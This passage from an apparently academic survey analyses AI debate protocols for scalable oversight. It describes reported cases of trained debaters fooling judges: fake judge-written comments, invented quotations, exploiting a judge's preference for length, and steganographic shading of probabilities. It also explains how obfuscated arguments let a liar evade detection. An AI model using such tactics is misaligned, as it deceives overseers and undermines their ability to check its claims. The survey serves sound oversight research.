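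Whether "almost always" is good enough depends on the task. A 1% chance of a deliberately wrong verdict may be fine when the overseer is grading thousands of exercises, but it is much harder to accept when the overseer is deciding whether to release a system that could do serious harm. Kartik and colleagues make the same complaint about virtual implementation in general, that the outcome in the unlucky cases can be very far from the desired one.

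### Mechanisms that work for all beliefs

All these results assume that the overseer starts near a situation she can describe. Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design*, object that the field assumes too much common knowledge among the players and the planner, and ask for mechanisms that work whatever the agents believe about one another. (Their 2026 work with Koh on AI agents has the same aim.)

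For partial implementation, they find that this demand often reduces to a simpler one. If the goal is a single outcome for each state, a mechanism exists for all possible beliefs exactly when truth-telling can be an ex post equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent is content to have told the truth even after learning everything the others knew, provided the others told the truth too. If every agent also knows its own preferences, truth-telling has to be a dominant strategy. The survey *Implementation theory* describes the results for dominant strategies as mainly negative.

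Full implementation costs more. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, study an example in which each of $I$ agents has some private information, and an agent's payoff depends on its own information with weight 1 and on each other agent's with weight $\gamma$. Every belief leads to the right outcome if

$$|\gamma|<\frac{1}{I-1}.$$

The limit is one half with three agents and one eighth with nine. So the other agents' combined information must matter less to an agent than its own does.

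The reason is that agents correct for the lies they expect. If an agent thinks the others will overstate their information by a total of 1, it understates its own by $\gamma$. With three agents and $\gamma=0.25$, suppose that each might misreport by up to 1. An agent that expects this of the other two has reason to misreport by at most 0.5. Once the agents realise this, the limit falls to 0.25, then to 0.125, and so on towards zero, so only truthful reports survive. With $\gamma=0.5$ the limit stays at 1, so the same reasoning doesn't rule out misreports of up to 1.

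This is a serious obstacle for judge panels. If the judges all care about whether an answer is correct, equally good evidence bears equally on the question, whichever judge has it. That puts the weight $\gamma$ near 1, and a weight of 1 is too high even for a panel of two. The limit is looser if each judge cares mainly about something only that judge can observe, but few overseers would want such a panel.

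Bergemann and Morris (2011), in *Robust implementation in general mechanisms*, show that a rule must satisfy a condition strictly stronger than Maskin's if every equilibrium is to give the right outcome under all possible beliefs. However, *The Robustness of Robust Implementation* proves for one class of settings that a mechanism that fully implements the best rule in this way still gives almost the best outcomes when the agents have only approximate common knowledge that their preferences fit the model.

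Hard evidence avoids these drawbacks, because Bob's best move is to show the judge any flaw he has found, whatever he and Alice believe about each other.

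## Debates in which honesty wins against any opponent

A reviewer who finds a line of code that leaks passwords can settle the argument by showing it to the judge, but many false conclusions have no flaw that is so easy to show. If a calculation with a million steps ends in the wrong total, the judge can't tell from the total alone, and will probably miss the error by spot-checking a few steps. A debate protocol should let Bob, the honest debater, lead the judge from the false total to one small statement that the judge can see is false. If Bob can do this whatever Alice says, he doesn't need to consider what she knows or expects. Researchers have proved such guarantees for several protocols, which differ in the problems they cover and in how much the honest debater has to compute.

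### An answer to every move

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They prove a version of this claim about winning strategies.

Take a judge who can compare any two holiday destinations but can't survey them all. Alice names a destination $x$ as the best, Bob answers with a rival $y$, and the judge picks the better of the two. Write $H(q,x,y)=1$ if the judge sides with Alice on question $q$. Alice has a sure win if

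$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

and she gets it by naming the best destination. In a debate with $n$ moves, she has a sure win if

$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2 \cdots:\ H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})=1.$$

Each $\forall$ covers every reply Bob could give, including replies that no sensible debater would give. So Alice doesn't have to guess how clever he is or what he thinks of her.

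Unlike those in a Stackelberg guarantee, the alternating symbols here range over single moves, not whole strategies. Alice's reply at each turn depends only on what Bob has already said, while a Stackelberg reply may also depend on what the opponent would do in situations that haven't arisen yet. Alice could therefore write down her replies to all of Bob's possible moves before meeting him, and that one list would beat every strategy he has.

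In a debate with a fixed number of turns, no draws and no hidden moves, one side always has a winning strategy. If Alice has no move that leaves her in a winning position, every move she makes leaves Bob in one. The designer therefore has to find a judge that always gives the winning strategy to the side telling the truth.

Irving and colleagues prove that such a judge exists for every problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. The judge's running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Without debaters, a judge with this time limit could settle only the problems it can solve itself. A single adviser would extend this only to problems whose solutions the judge can check.

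*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer, the judge has to read only about 23 bits of the debate. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit pointer and the three values at that gate.

In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater, Bob, needs far more computing power than the judge, because he has to be able to count primes himself to find the false half each time. For numbers up to 200 binary digits long, the judge needs about 200 rounds and one primality test, but the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take Bob roughly $10^{30}$ steps. They assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, so the proof doesn't cover cases where Bob can't find the false half.

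They also assume a judge that is limited but never makes mistakes. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. A search algorithm played both debaters, who took turns revealing pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the debaters chose them. The honest player's share fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* similarly proposes measuring any debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is.

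### Honest debaters with limited computers

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited computing power on the honest side. The liar may still have it. Everyone starts with the same procedure, a list of instructions in which some steps call for human judgement. If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, the debate is short:

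1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step.
2. Bob carries it out too and points to a step that Alice got wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

A record that leads to a false result must contain at least one wrong step, even if the liar who produced it has unlimited computing power. Finding that step takes Bob about as much computation as carrying out the procedure. For a procedure with $T$ steps, each debater's work grows in proportion to $T\log T$, while the number of human judgements doesn't depend on $T$. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the efficiency of both the honest debater and the judge.

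Human raters often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version of debate that allows for this. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and states a probability of three quarters that a rater would call it flawed. If Bob thinks this figure is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a set of raters whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

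If Bob doesn't object, a random number decides whether the procedure treats the study as flawed. Alice and Bob each supply part of the number by questioning a separate copy of the other, and the two parts are combined so that the result is random as long as one side is honest. This use of cross-examination doesn't depend on what either debater thinks the other will do.

The honest side no longer wins with certainty. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least three fifths and a false one with probability at most two fifths, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked this theorem with the proof software Lean. The number of judgements grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how strongly the final result responds to small shifts in the raters' opinions, and doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. It can still be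 large. With $K=1$, the constants in the published protocol require the judge to collect about 20 million judgements on the disputed step.

Doubly-efficient debate covers problems whose solutions a person could check by reading every step, given enough time. Alice may first have to find the solution, such as a plan for the caffeine review and a justification for it. The guarantee doesn't extend to conclusions without a record of manageable length that a person could check. For such conclusions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments that are easy to make but extremely hard to refute.

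This kind of debate also doesn't help much when a claim rests on a large tree of other claims. If each claim rests on 600 others and the tree has three levels, there are 216 million claims at the bottom. The judge would have to check only one of them, but the debaters would have to work through them all.

### Sampling one sub-claim at a time

Li and colleagues avoid most of that work by requiring arguments that can survive a few errors. Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator, a simple rule that turns the answers to a set of sub-claims into an answer to the claim above them. The designer also sets a depth $d$ and a limit $\rho$ on how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

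1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits it into sub-claims and says which are true. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the answer she has just given, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the figure is above $\rho$, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the new question, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the debate has gone down $d$ levels.
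5. The judge answers the last sub-claim directly. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her, and Bob wins if not.

The measure of sensitivity in step 3 is fractional block sensitivity, a concept from the theory of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$ so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as low as possible. That lowest sum is the fractional block sensitivity:

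$$\mathrm{fbs}=\min\Big\{\sum_i t_i\ :\ t_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive block } B\Big\}.$$

Bob then draws sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\mathrm{fbs}$.

To see why this catches lies, suppose Alice's answer to the current question is false. Some of her answers about the sub-claims must then be false too, or the aggregator would have produced the true answer. Correcting all the false ones would reverse the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights add up to at most $\rho$. Bob therefore draws a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$, and Alice has to defend it at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After $d$ levels,

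$$P(\text{Alice loses})\ \ge\ \rho^{-d}.$$

In Li and colleagues' example, a claim stands if a majority of the published papers support it, and Alice says two thirds of them do. Suppose there are 600 papers and she lists 400 as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 300 really support it, so at least 100 of her 400 entries are false. If Bob picks one of the 400 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false entry. In the formula, any 100 of the 400 papers form a sensitive block. The lowest weights are 1/100 for each of the 400, which add up to 4, so $\rho=4$.

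Whether a paper supports the claim might in turn depend on a two-thirds majority of its statistical checks, and each check on a two-thirds majority of several reruns. At depth 3, one run of the debate catches a lie about the main claim with probability at least $(1/4)^3=1/64$. An honest Alice never loses a run, so the judge can reject her answer after a single loss. A liar survives 293 independent runs with probability at most $(63/64)^{293}$, or just under 1%. Each run ends with one question for the human judge, who answers 293 in total.

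Li and colleagues contrast this with a case in which Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single false entry would overturn the majority. Each of the 50 papers is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. With a limit of 4, Bob objects and Alice loses at once, even if all 50 papers really support the claim.

The table assumes that the same kind of argument recurs at all three levels.

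| What Alice says | Sensitivity | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 of 600 papers support it; a majority is enough | 2.25 | At least 1 in 11.4 | 51 |
| 400 of 600 support it; a majority is enough | 4 | At least 1 in 64 | 293 |
| All 10 conditions hold; the claim needs all 10 | 10 | At least 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 50 of 99 support it; a majority is enough | 50 | At least 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |

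An honest Alice wins only if she can find a decomposition that stays within the limit at every level, and some true claims have none. A proof in which 100 lemmas must all hold has a sensitivity of 100, as does any other argument with 100 steps that must all hold. Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that we should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step and would collapse if one of those judgements were wrong. That seems right for a literature review but is less persuasive for a safety case in which every one of a dozen safeguards has to work.

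The aggregator must also reject misleading decompositions. If Alice leaves 300 papers with evidence against her conclusion off her list, the conclusion may be false even if every entry is true. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check whether a decomposition is sound, and much depends on this assumption.

No other protocol of this type can do much better. Li and colleagues prove that any method of checking such a tree that errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ needs at least

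$$m\ \ge\ (1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^{d}$$

questions when every decomposition in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the questions at the bottom are all different. For $\rho=4$, $d=3$ and a 1% error rate, that is 63 questions, compared with 293 in the protocol. For the 50-of-99 argument it is 122,500. However the checker spreads $m$ questions over the tree, there is some set of answers that would reverse the main conclusion and that the checker hits with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. The count includes Bob's own consultations of human judgement as well as the judge's. The bound assumes that nobody can learn about human judgement except by asking one question at a time, so a protocol that beat it would have to exploit some further knowledge of how people judge.

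### What each debater has to know

Of the four things that might be common knowledge, these guarantees require some to be known and none to be commonly known.

| What a debater has to know | 2018 debate | Doubly-efficient debate | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | Both debaters | Both debaters | Both debaters, including the aggregator |
| The true answers | Both, at every turn | Both, by carrying out the procedure | Alice, for each sub-claim she lists |
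| How the judge will decide | Both | Both | Alice |
| The other's aims and abilities | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, if Alice wrongly thinks that the aggregator requires unanimity, she may submit the wrong decomposition and lose with a true claim. If she knows that it requires a majority but doubts whether Bob knows this, her honest strategy still wins every run, because Bob cannot turn a true sub-claim into a false one. If Bob knows the rule but suspects that Alice has misread it, he still does the same calculation and draws from the same probabilities. The verdict therefore does not depend on whether either debater knows that the other knows the rule.

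Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the papers, not which ones Alice has misreported. A short computer program could play Bob for a simple aggregator such as majority vote, provided that Alice can't predict its random draws. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a single AI system proves its results to the judge without an opponent. According to Li and colleagues, this works for computations whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements were corrupted, or when those judgements have a special algebraic structure.

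Sampling guarantees Bob a minimum chance of winning against any Alice, which is all the overseer needs. It is not quite a dominant strategy in the economists' sense, because if Bob knows which entries are false, he wins more often by picking one of them. Prover-estimator debate, the earlier protocol for the same class of problems, gives Bob only a Stackelberg guarantee, as shown in the paper that introduced it, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

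Alice's beliefs about Bob don't change his chance of catching a lie, but they can still affect whether she wants to be honest. If she thinks he never checks anything, she expects a lie to win as surely as the truth, and she may choose whichever takes less work. Even if Bob does his part, a lie in a single run might have only a 1 in 64 chance of losing, so she may prefer to lie if the effort of finding the true answer outweighs 1/64 of the value of a win. After 293 runs the chance of losing is 99%, so she would lie only if honesty took a great deal of effort or if she seriously doubted that Bob would do his part.

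Small errors of fact do much more damage than doubts about the opponent. Suppose an honest Alice is right at the upper levels but gets 1% of the bottom-level answers wrong. She loses about one run in 100, so her chance of winning all 293 is 5%. The overseer could tolerate a few losses, but a liar may lose as few as one run in 64. Telling an honest Alice from such a liar with 99% reliability would take about 8,500 runs. Occasional errors by the judge would have the same effect.

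To conclude that an accepted claim is probably true, the overseer must know that Bob did his part. To conclude that a rejected claim is false, she must know that Alice was competent and had a decomposition within the limit. She can learn this by testing each debater separately, without asking what either believes about the other.

### Whether training finds the winning strategy

A strategy that wins against everyone is useful only if the AI systems play it. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why training a system against copies of itself should lead to the best strategy. They worried about cycles in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. The first debater to start lying again would then win.

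An early attempt to train debaters, in 2023, didn't make judges significantly more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did improve accuracy on reading-comprehension questions for which they assigned each debater a side.

The most informative test is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, which they left unchanged, judged whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

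Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, she was inserting comments written as if by the judge in almost every solution. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, she didn't learn these tricks, although she still took mathematical shortcuts. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak without Bob was 72.6%, and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

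Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues feared, by playing each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both players improved at first and seemed to level off about 40% of the way through, with no clear cycling. Even when prompted to give wrong answers, Alice learned during training to ignore the prompt and solve the problems. The premise therefore held fairly well for the debater who proposes an answer.

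Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and he had learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Against a weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. When the length of his criticisms was not limited, he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless the designer restricts them. They used limits of 50 to 150 words, which also prevent Bob from properly explaining a subtle error.

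The theory gives no reason to expect Bob to be honest. When Alice is right and the judge never errs, Bob loses whatever he does, so his reward doesn't favour honesty. If the judge sometimes errs, he can win only by misleading it, and training will teach him to do that. Bob was capable of honesty. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for classifying solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well, but when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly.

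A willing critic isn't always useful, either. Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their debaters, found that debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

These experiments used free-form arguments, so they don't directly test the protocol of Li and colleagues. A program in Bob's place would not need to write criticisms and would have no incentive to mislead the judge. Alice would still need training, and the incentive in a single run is weak. At depth 3 with $\rho=4$, honesty wins every time and a lie may win 98.4% of the time. A training process that rewards single runs would have to detect that difference of 1.6 percentage points amid other noise, while rewarding blocks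 of 293 runs requires 293 judgements per answer. Li and colleagues report no experiment on whether training finds the honest strategy.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even if Alice always wins honestly, many strategies win, and rewarding her for winning doesn't determine which one she uses. The paper studies doubly-efficient debate, where the judge allows Alice's stated probabilities to be slightly off, by up to 1/600 when $K=1$. Alice can shade her probabilities up or down within this margin depending on a fact unrelated to the question. Each shaded probability reveals almost nothing about that fact, but the information grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the verdict remains correct. An AI system with its own aims could use this freedom to influence what the overseer believes about other matters. The paper proposes that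 Bob also look for probabilities that lean persistently in one direction over many rounds, which narrows the margin but gives the judge more to check.

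## Debates and cross-examination that depend on what the other side will do

Sampling sub-claims at random works for arguments that can survive a few errors. If a single false step among a million would overturn the conclusion, Bob has to find that step, and he may have no practical way to do so. Researchers have proposed cross-examination and a protocol called prover-estimator debate to help honest debaters with long arguments. Both can make the outcome depend on how well one debater predicts the other.

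### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography, to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice says that it is prime. She picks some number $X$ and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and that it has none above $X$. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't tell which. If he could tell for every choice of $X$, he could factor RSA-2048.

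Alice can build such an argument for almost any false conclusion $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that is related to the question, sounds like something an honest debater would say and is about 50% likely to be true. She then claims both $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". If $A$ is true, the second claim is false, and if $A$ is false, the first is. She splits each claim in a similar way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and she doesn't know which either. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

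They doubt that the prime-number version would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they found that debaters could build obfuscated arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones for all the physics questions in their experiments. Honest arguments also had dozens of steps, many of which could undermine the whole argument if wrong. At the last step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

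When Bob finds no flaw, the judge has to ask whether he would have found one. Suppose the judge gives Alice's conclusion a 50% chance before the debate, and Bob finds a flaw with probability $f$ if there is one. If he finds nothing, the chance that Alice is right becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5(1-f)}=\frac{1}{2-f}.$$

With $f=0.9$ that is 91%, but with $f=0.001$ it is still 50%, so the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. An honest Alice may be sure that Bob would have found any flaw, but her confidence may come from an intuition about physics problems that she can't put into an argument.

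A dishonest Alice also has to estimate what Bob knows, since her lie is safe only if he can't find the false claim. If the two run on the same model and she can't find it herself, she can infer that he probably can't either.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination deals with arguments that have an easily found flaw, which the debater can move to another step by changing what a term means. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed it at OpenAI in late 2019, using human debaters and physics puzzles (*Writeup*). In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. Alice argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not rise, so the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, greater displacement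 would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. Alice switches to whichever meaning protects the step that Bob attacks.

Under the rules, Bob can ask the earlier copy of Alice a question of up to 200 characters. The copy has seen the debate only up to the statement he asks about, so it doesn't know which step he will attack. Bob can ask roughly ten times and show the judge any answer he likes. If the copies say "only the ice", he attacks the inference to an overflow. If they say "ice and air", he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction.

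When only one word is ambiguous, Bob can ask Alice about it before choosing his attack, so he doesn't have to predict her answer. But a very long computation has too many intermediate states for him to ask about each one. To find where Alice's answers become inconsistent, he has to know how she would answer questions he never asks. Barnes and colleagues assume that he knows this, because the debaters are copies of each other. If the debaters also have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

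Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Bob can question as many copies of Alice as he likes, but none of them can identify which claim is false.

### Copies that must answer alike

An honest debater can also lose under cross-examination, because her copies have to give matching answers without talking to each other. Suppose an honest Alice writes "the iceberg" without noticing the ambiguity, and each copy takes it to mean only the ice with probability 0.9. If Bob asks ten copies, they all agree about 35% of the time. In the other 65% of debates, he has a contradiction to show the judge, although Alice never changed her story. Even if each copy chooses the same meaning 99% of the time, he gets a contradiction in about one debate in ten. A commenter on the write-up pointed out that a debater could deliberately ask a question so obscure that honest copies would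 probably answer it differently.

Part of the problem is that Bob chooses which answers the judge sees. If the judge saw all ten, one odd answer would look like a slip, while an even split would look like evasion. But the judge would have more to read.

Shared weights make the copies more alike but don't guarantee matching answers. Given the same context, two copies have the same probability of giving each answer, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. A developer can switch off the randomness so that the copies answer the same question identically, but Bob can word the question in two ways, and a small change in wording may lead a copy to choose the other meaning. Alice has also seen more of the debate than her copies. In the word game that Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues ran, most models coordinated poorly with copies of themselves that had different information.

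A better safeguard is for Alice to define her terms when she makes a claim. Every copy then has the definition and knows that the others have it, so it is common knowledge within the team. Barnes and Christiano expected that a version of the rules with human teammates would encourage such definitions. But definitions only cover the ambiguities that Alice foresees.

Barnes and colleagues also worry about a dishonest debater, who wants her copies to agree with one another but be unpredictable to Bob, who is also a copy. They compare this to rock, paper, scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They think this game has no equilibrium.

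Whether they are right depends on how many players can change strategy at once. If only one can, all four choosing rock is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who switched would no longer match their teammate. But training changes all the copies on a team together. A team that always chooses rock then loses to one that always chooses paper, and teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time. Whatever one team does, the other has a reply that beats it on average, so training could keep cycling through strategies without settling on one.

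### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes that Bob should no longer have to find the flaw. Instead he estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. The designer sets a depth $d$ and a stability limit $\rho$. Under the rules in the July 2026 version, which corrected an error in the main theorem, the debate runs as follows:

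1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. Alice earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
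4. A random draw from those probabilities picks one combination, and the aggregator turns it into 1 if the claim would be true and 0 if not. If Alice said "too low", she earns this number minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the debate has gone down $d$ levels. The payments grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level.
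6. At the bottom, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten steps, all of which must hold. One step is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that exactly one step is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each step a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and calls his 90% too low, she gains 0.1 if the step is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, which averages zero. In the older kind of debate, Bob had to pick the false step himself.

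But Bob could give the same estimates when all ten steps are true. He would then be completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points out on each step. With a second level of ten steps, he could be only one point out on each. The growing payments are meant to make up for this. They do so only if the argument is $\rho$-stable, which means that errors in the sub-claims carry over to the main claim by at most a factor of $\rho$:

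$$P(\text{wrong on sub-claim } i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{wrong on the main claim})\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

This condition is the limit on fractional block sensitivity in Li and colleagues' protocol, applied to the true answers. An argument whose ten steps must all hold has $\rho=10$. If the designer sets $\rho=4$, an honest Alice with two levels of such steps earns only 0.01 against the Bob just described. She would earn $1/4^3$, or about 0.016, against an accurate Bob, so Bob gains by misjudging her. The protocol can therefore fail to reward a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable.

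*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves two guarantees. The first concerns an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can correctly answer every sub-claim in it. She earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The second covers every other case. For each strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

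$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more. This guarantee doesn't require stability. It is an average over the questions in training, so a false answer may still earn a good reward on a particular question.

The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the proof's upper bound on his effort grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims at each split. For ten sub-claims, that factor is over a billion. Bob may need less effort than the bound allows, but the theorem guarantees little for arguments that split into more than a few sub-claims at a time.

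*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises the protocol for other researchers. Barnes replied in the comments that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. The aim had been to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and an overseer who trusts neither avoids being fooled but doesn't achieve this. The protocol's usefulness therefore depends on how often true conclusions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

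### A reply that depends on Alice's habits

An honest Alice doesn't need to know anything about Bob's strategy. Bob's guarantee is a Stackelberg one, in which he responds to Alice's strategy, because the estimates that defeat one dishonest Alice may fail against another.

The proof takes Alice's strategy as given and starts Bob with equal probabilities for every combination of sub-claims. It then looks for a pattern in Alice's behaviour that would, on average, reveal a difference between Bob's probabilities and the truth, adjusts his probabilities to remove that difference, and repeats until no large difference remains. Bob's final probabilities depend on Alice's strategy because a different strategy would lead to different adjustments. Each adjustment also uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. So the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't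 give a practical way to build one.

Return to the ten steps that must all hold, with $d=1$ and $\rho=10$. An honest Alice earns $1/10^2=0.01$ against an accurate Bob. A dishonest Alice can't find the false step in any one argument, but because of the way she writes, it is the last step 12% of the time and each of the others slightly less than 10% of the time. She always picks the last step and says that Bob's probability for it is too high. Her average payoff depends on how well he knows her habit:

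| Bob's estimate that the last step is false | Alice's average payoff from lying | Her payoff from honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 11% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 12% | 0 | 0.01 |

If Bob assumes that all ten steps are equally risky, his estimate is off by two percentage points and Alice earns twice as much by lying as by being honest. If he learns to say 12% and she changes her style so that the first step is the weak one, he is wrong again. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob would pick one of the ten steps at random and find the false one 10% of the time, regardless of Alice's habits.

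Bob therefore needs an accurate belief about Alice's strategy, and Alice has to believe that he has one. She sees his probabilities before she picks a step, but she decides whether to lie before she sees his probabilities for the sub-claims. If she expects him to say 10%, she will expect to gain by lying, even if he would have said 12%.

These are only two levels of belief, and small doubts don't make the scheme collapse as they do in the electronic mail game. Bob loses another 0.01 for each extra percentage point of error on the last step. But the reward for honesty is so small that, with $\rho=4$, an error of 0.4 percentage points at the bottom is enough to cancel it at depth 3, and one part in four million is enough at depth 10. The debate can tolerate some doubt at any fixed depth, but the amount shrinks very fast as the debate gets deeper.

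### Learning the opponent in training

Defenders of the protocol can reply that Bob doesn't have to reason about Alice. During training he meets her many thousands of times, and each mistake in his estimates lowers his reward. If she keeps picking the last step, he learns from the human judgements how often it is false. He would need about 4,000 such judgements to estimate the 12% to within one percentage point, which is feasible if an AI model judges in place of the human. Alice also helps him by choosing the steps on which he is most wrong.

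However, Bob has to learn faster than Alice changes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that she learns from debates in which he already has nearly the best reply to her current strategy. Bob then relies on a record of Alice's past behaviour instead of common knowledge, but that record is a good guide only while she keeps behaving the same way.

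Bob must also be able to learn what Alice knows. In the comments on the summary, Irving wrote that any such scheme needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". Irving thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if the two are similar models and Bob can see her thoughts or her context. If she is much stronger, she may be able to exploit distinctions that he can't learn to make.

Experiments offer only indirect support. Kenton and colleagues trained Alice and Bob together in debate, which closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on a judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. But Bob read Alice's solution before criticising it, so he could respond to it without knowing her habits. The researchers think this gave him an advantage, since Alice had to write a solution that would stand up to any criticism he might choose.

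Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, and used a larger model to judge the final sub-claims. They updated Bob in every round of training and Alice in every fifth. In the main runs, Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60% and Alice's strategy hardly changed. Her sub-claims often had little to do with the claim she was meant to support.

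Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through training, and not merely to the size of the models, though they don't regard it as a refutation of the protocol. Their evidence for this explanation is weak because they tested no large model and kept the debates shallow. Alice's strategy hardly changed, so Bob can't have struggled because it kept shifting. He seems to have been unable to judge the sub-claims at all, even with the passage in front of him.

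### What the safety case requires

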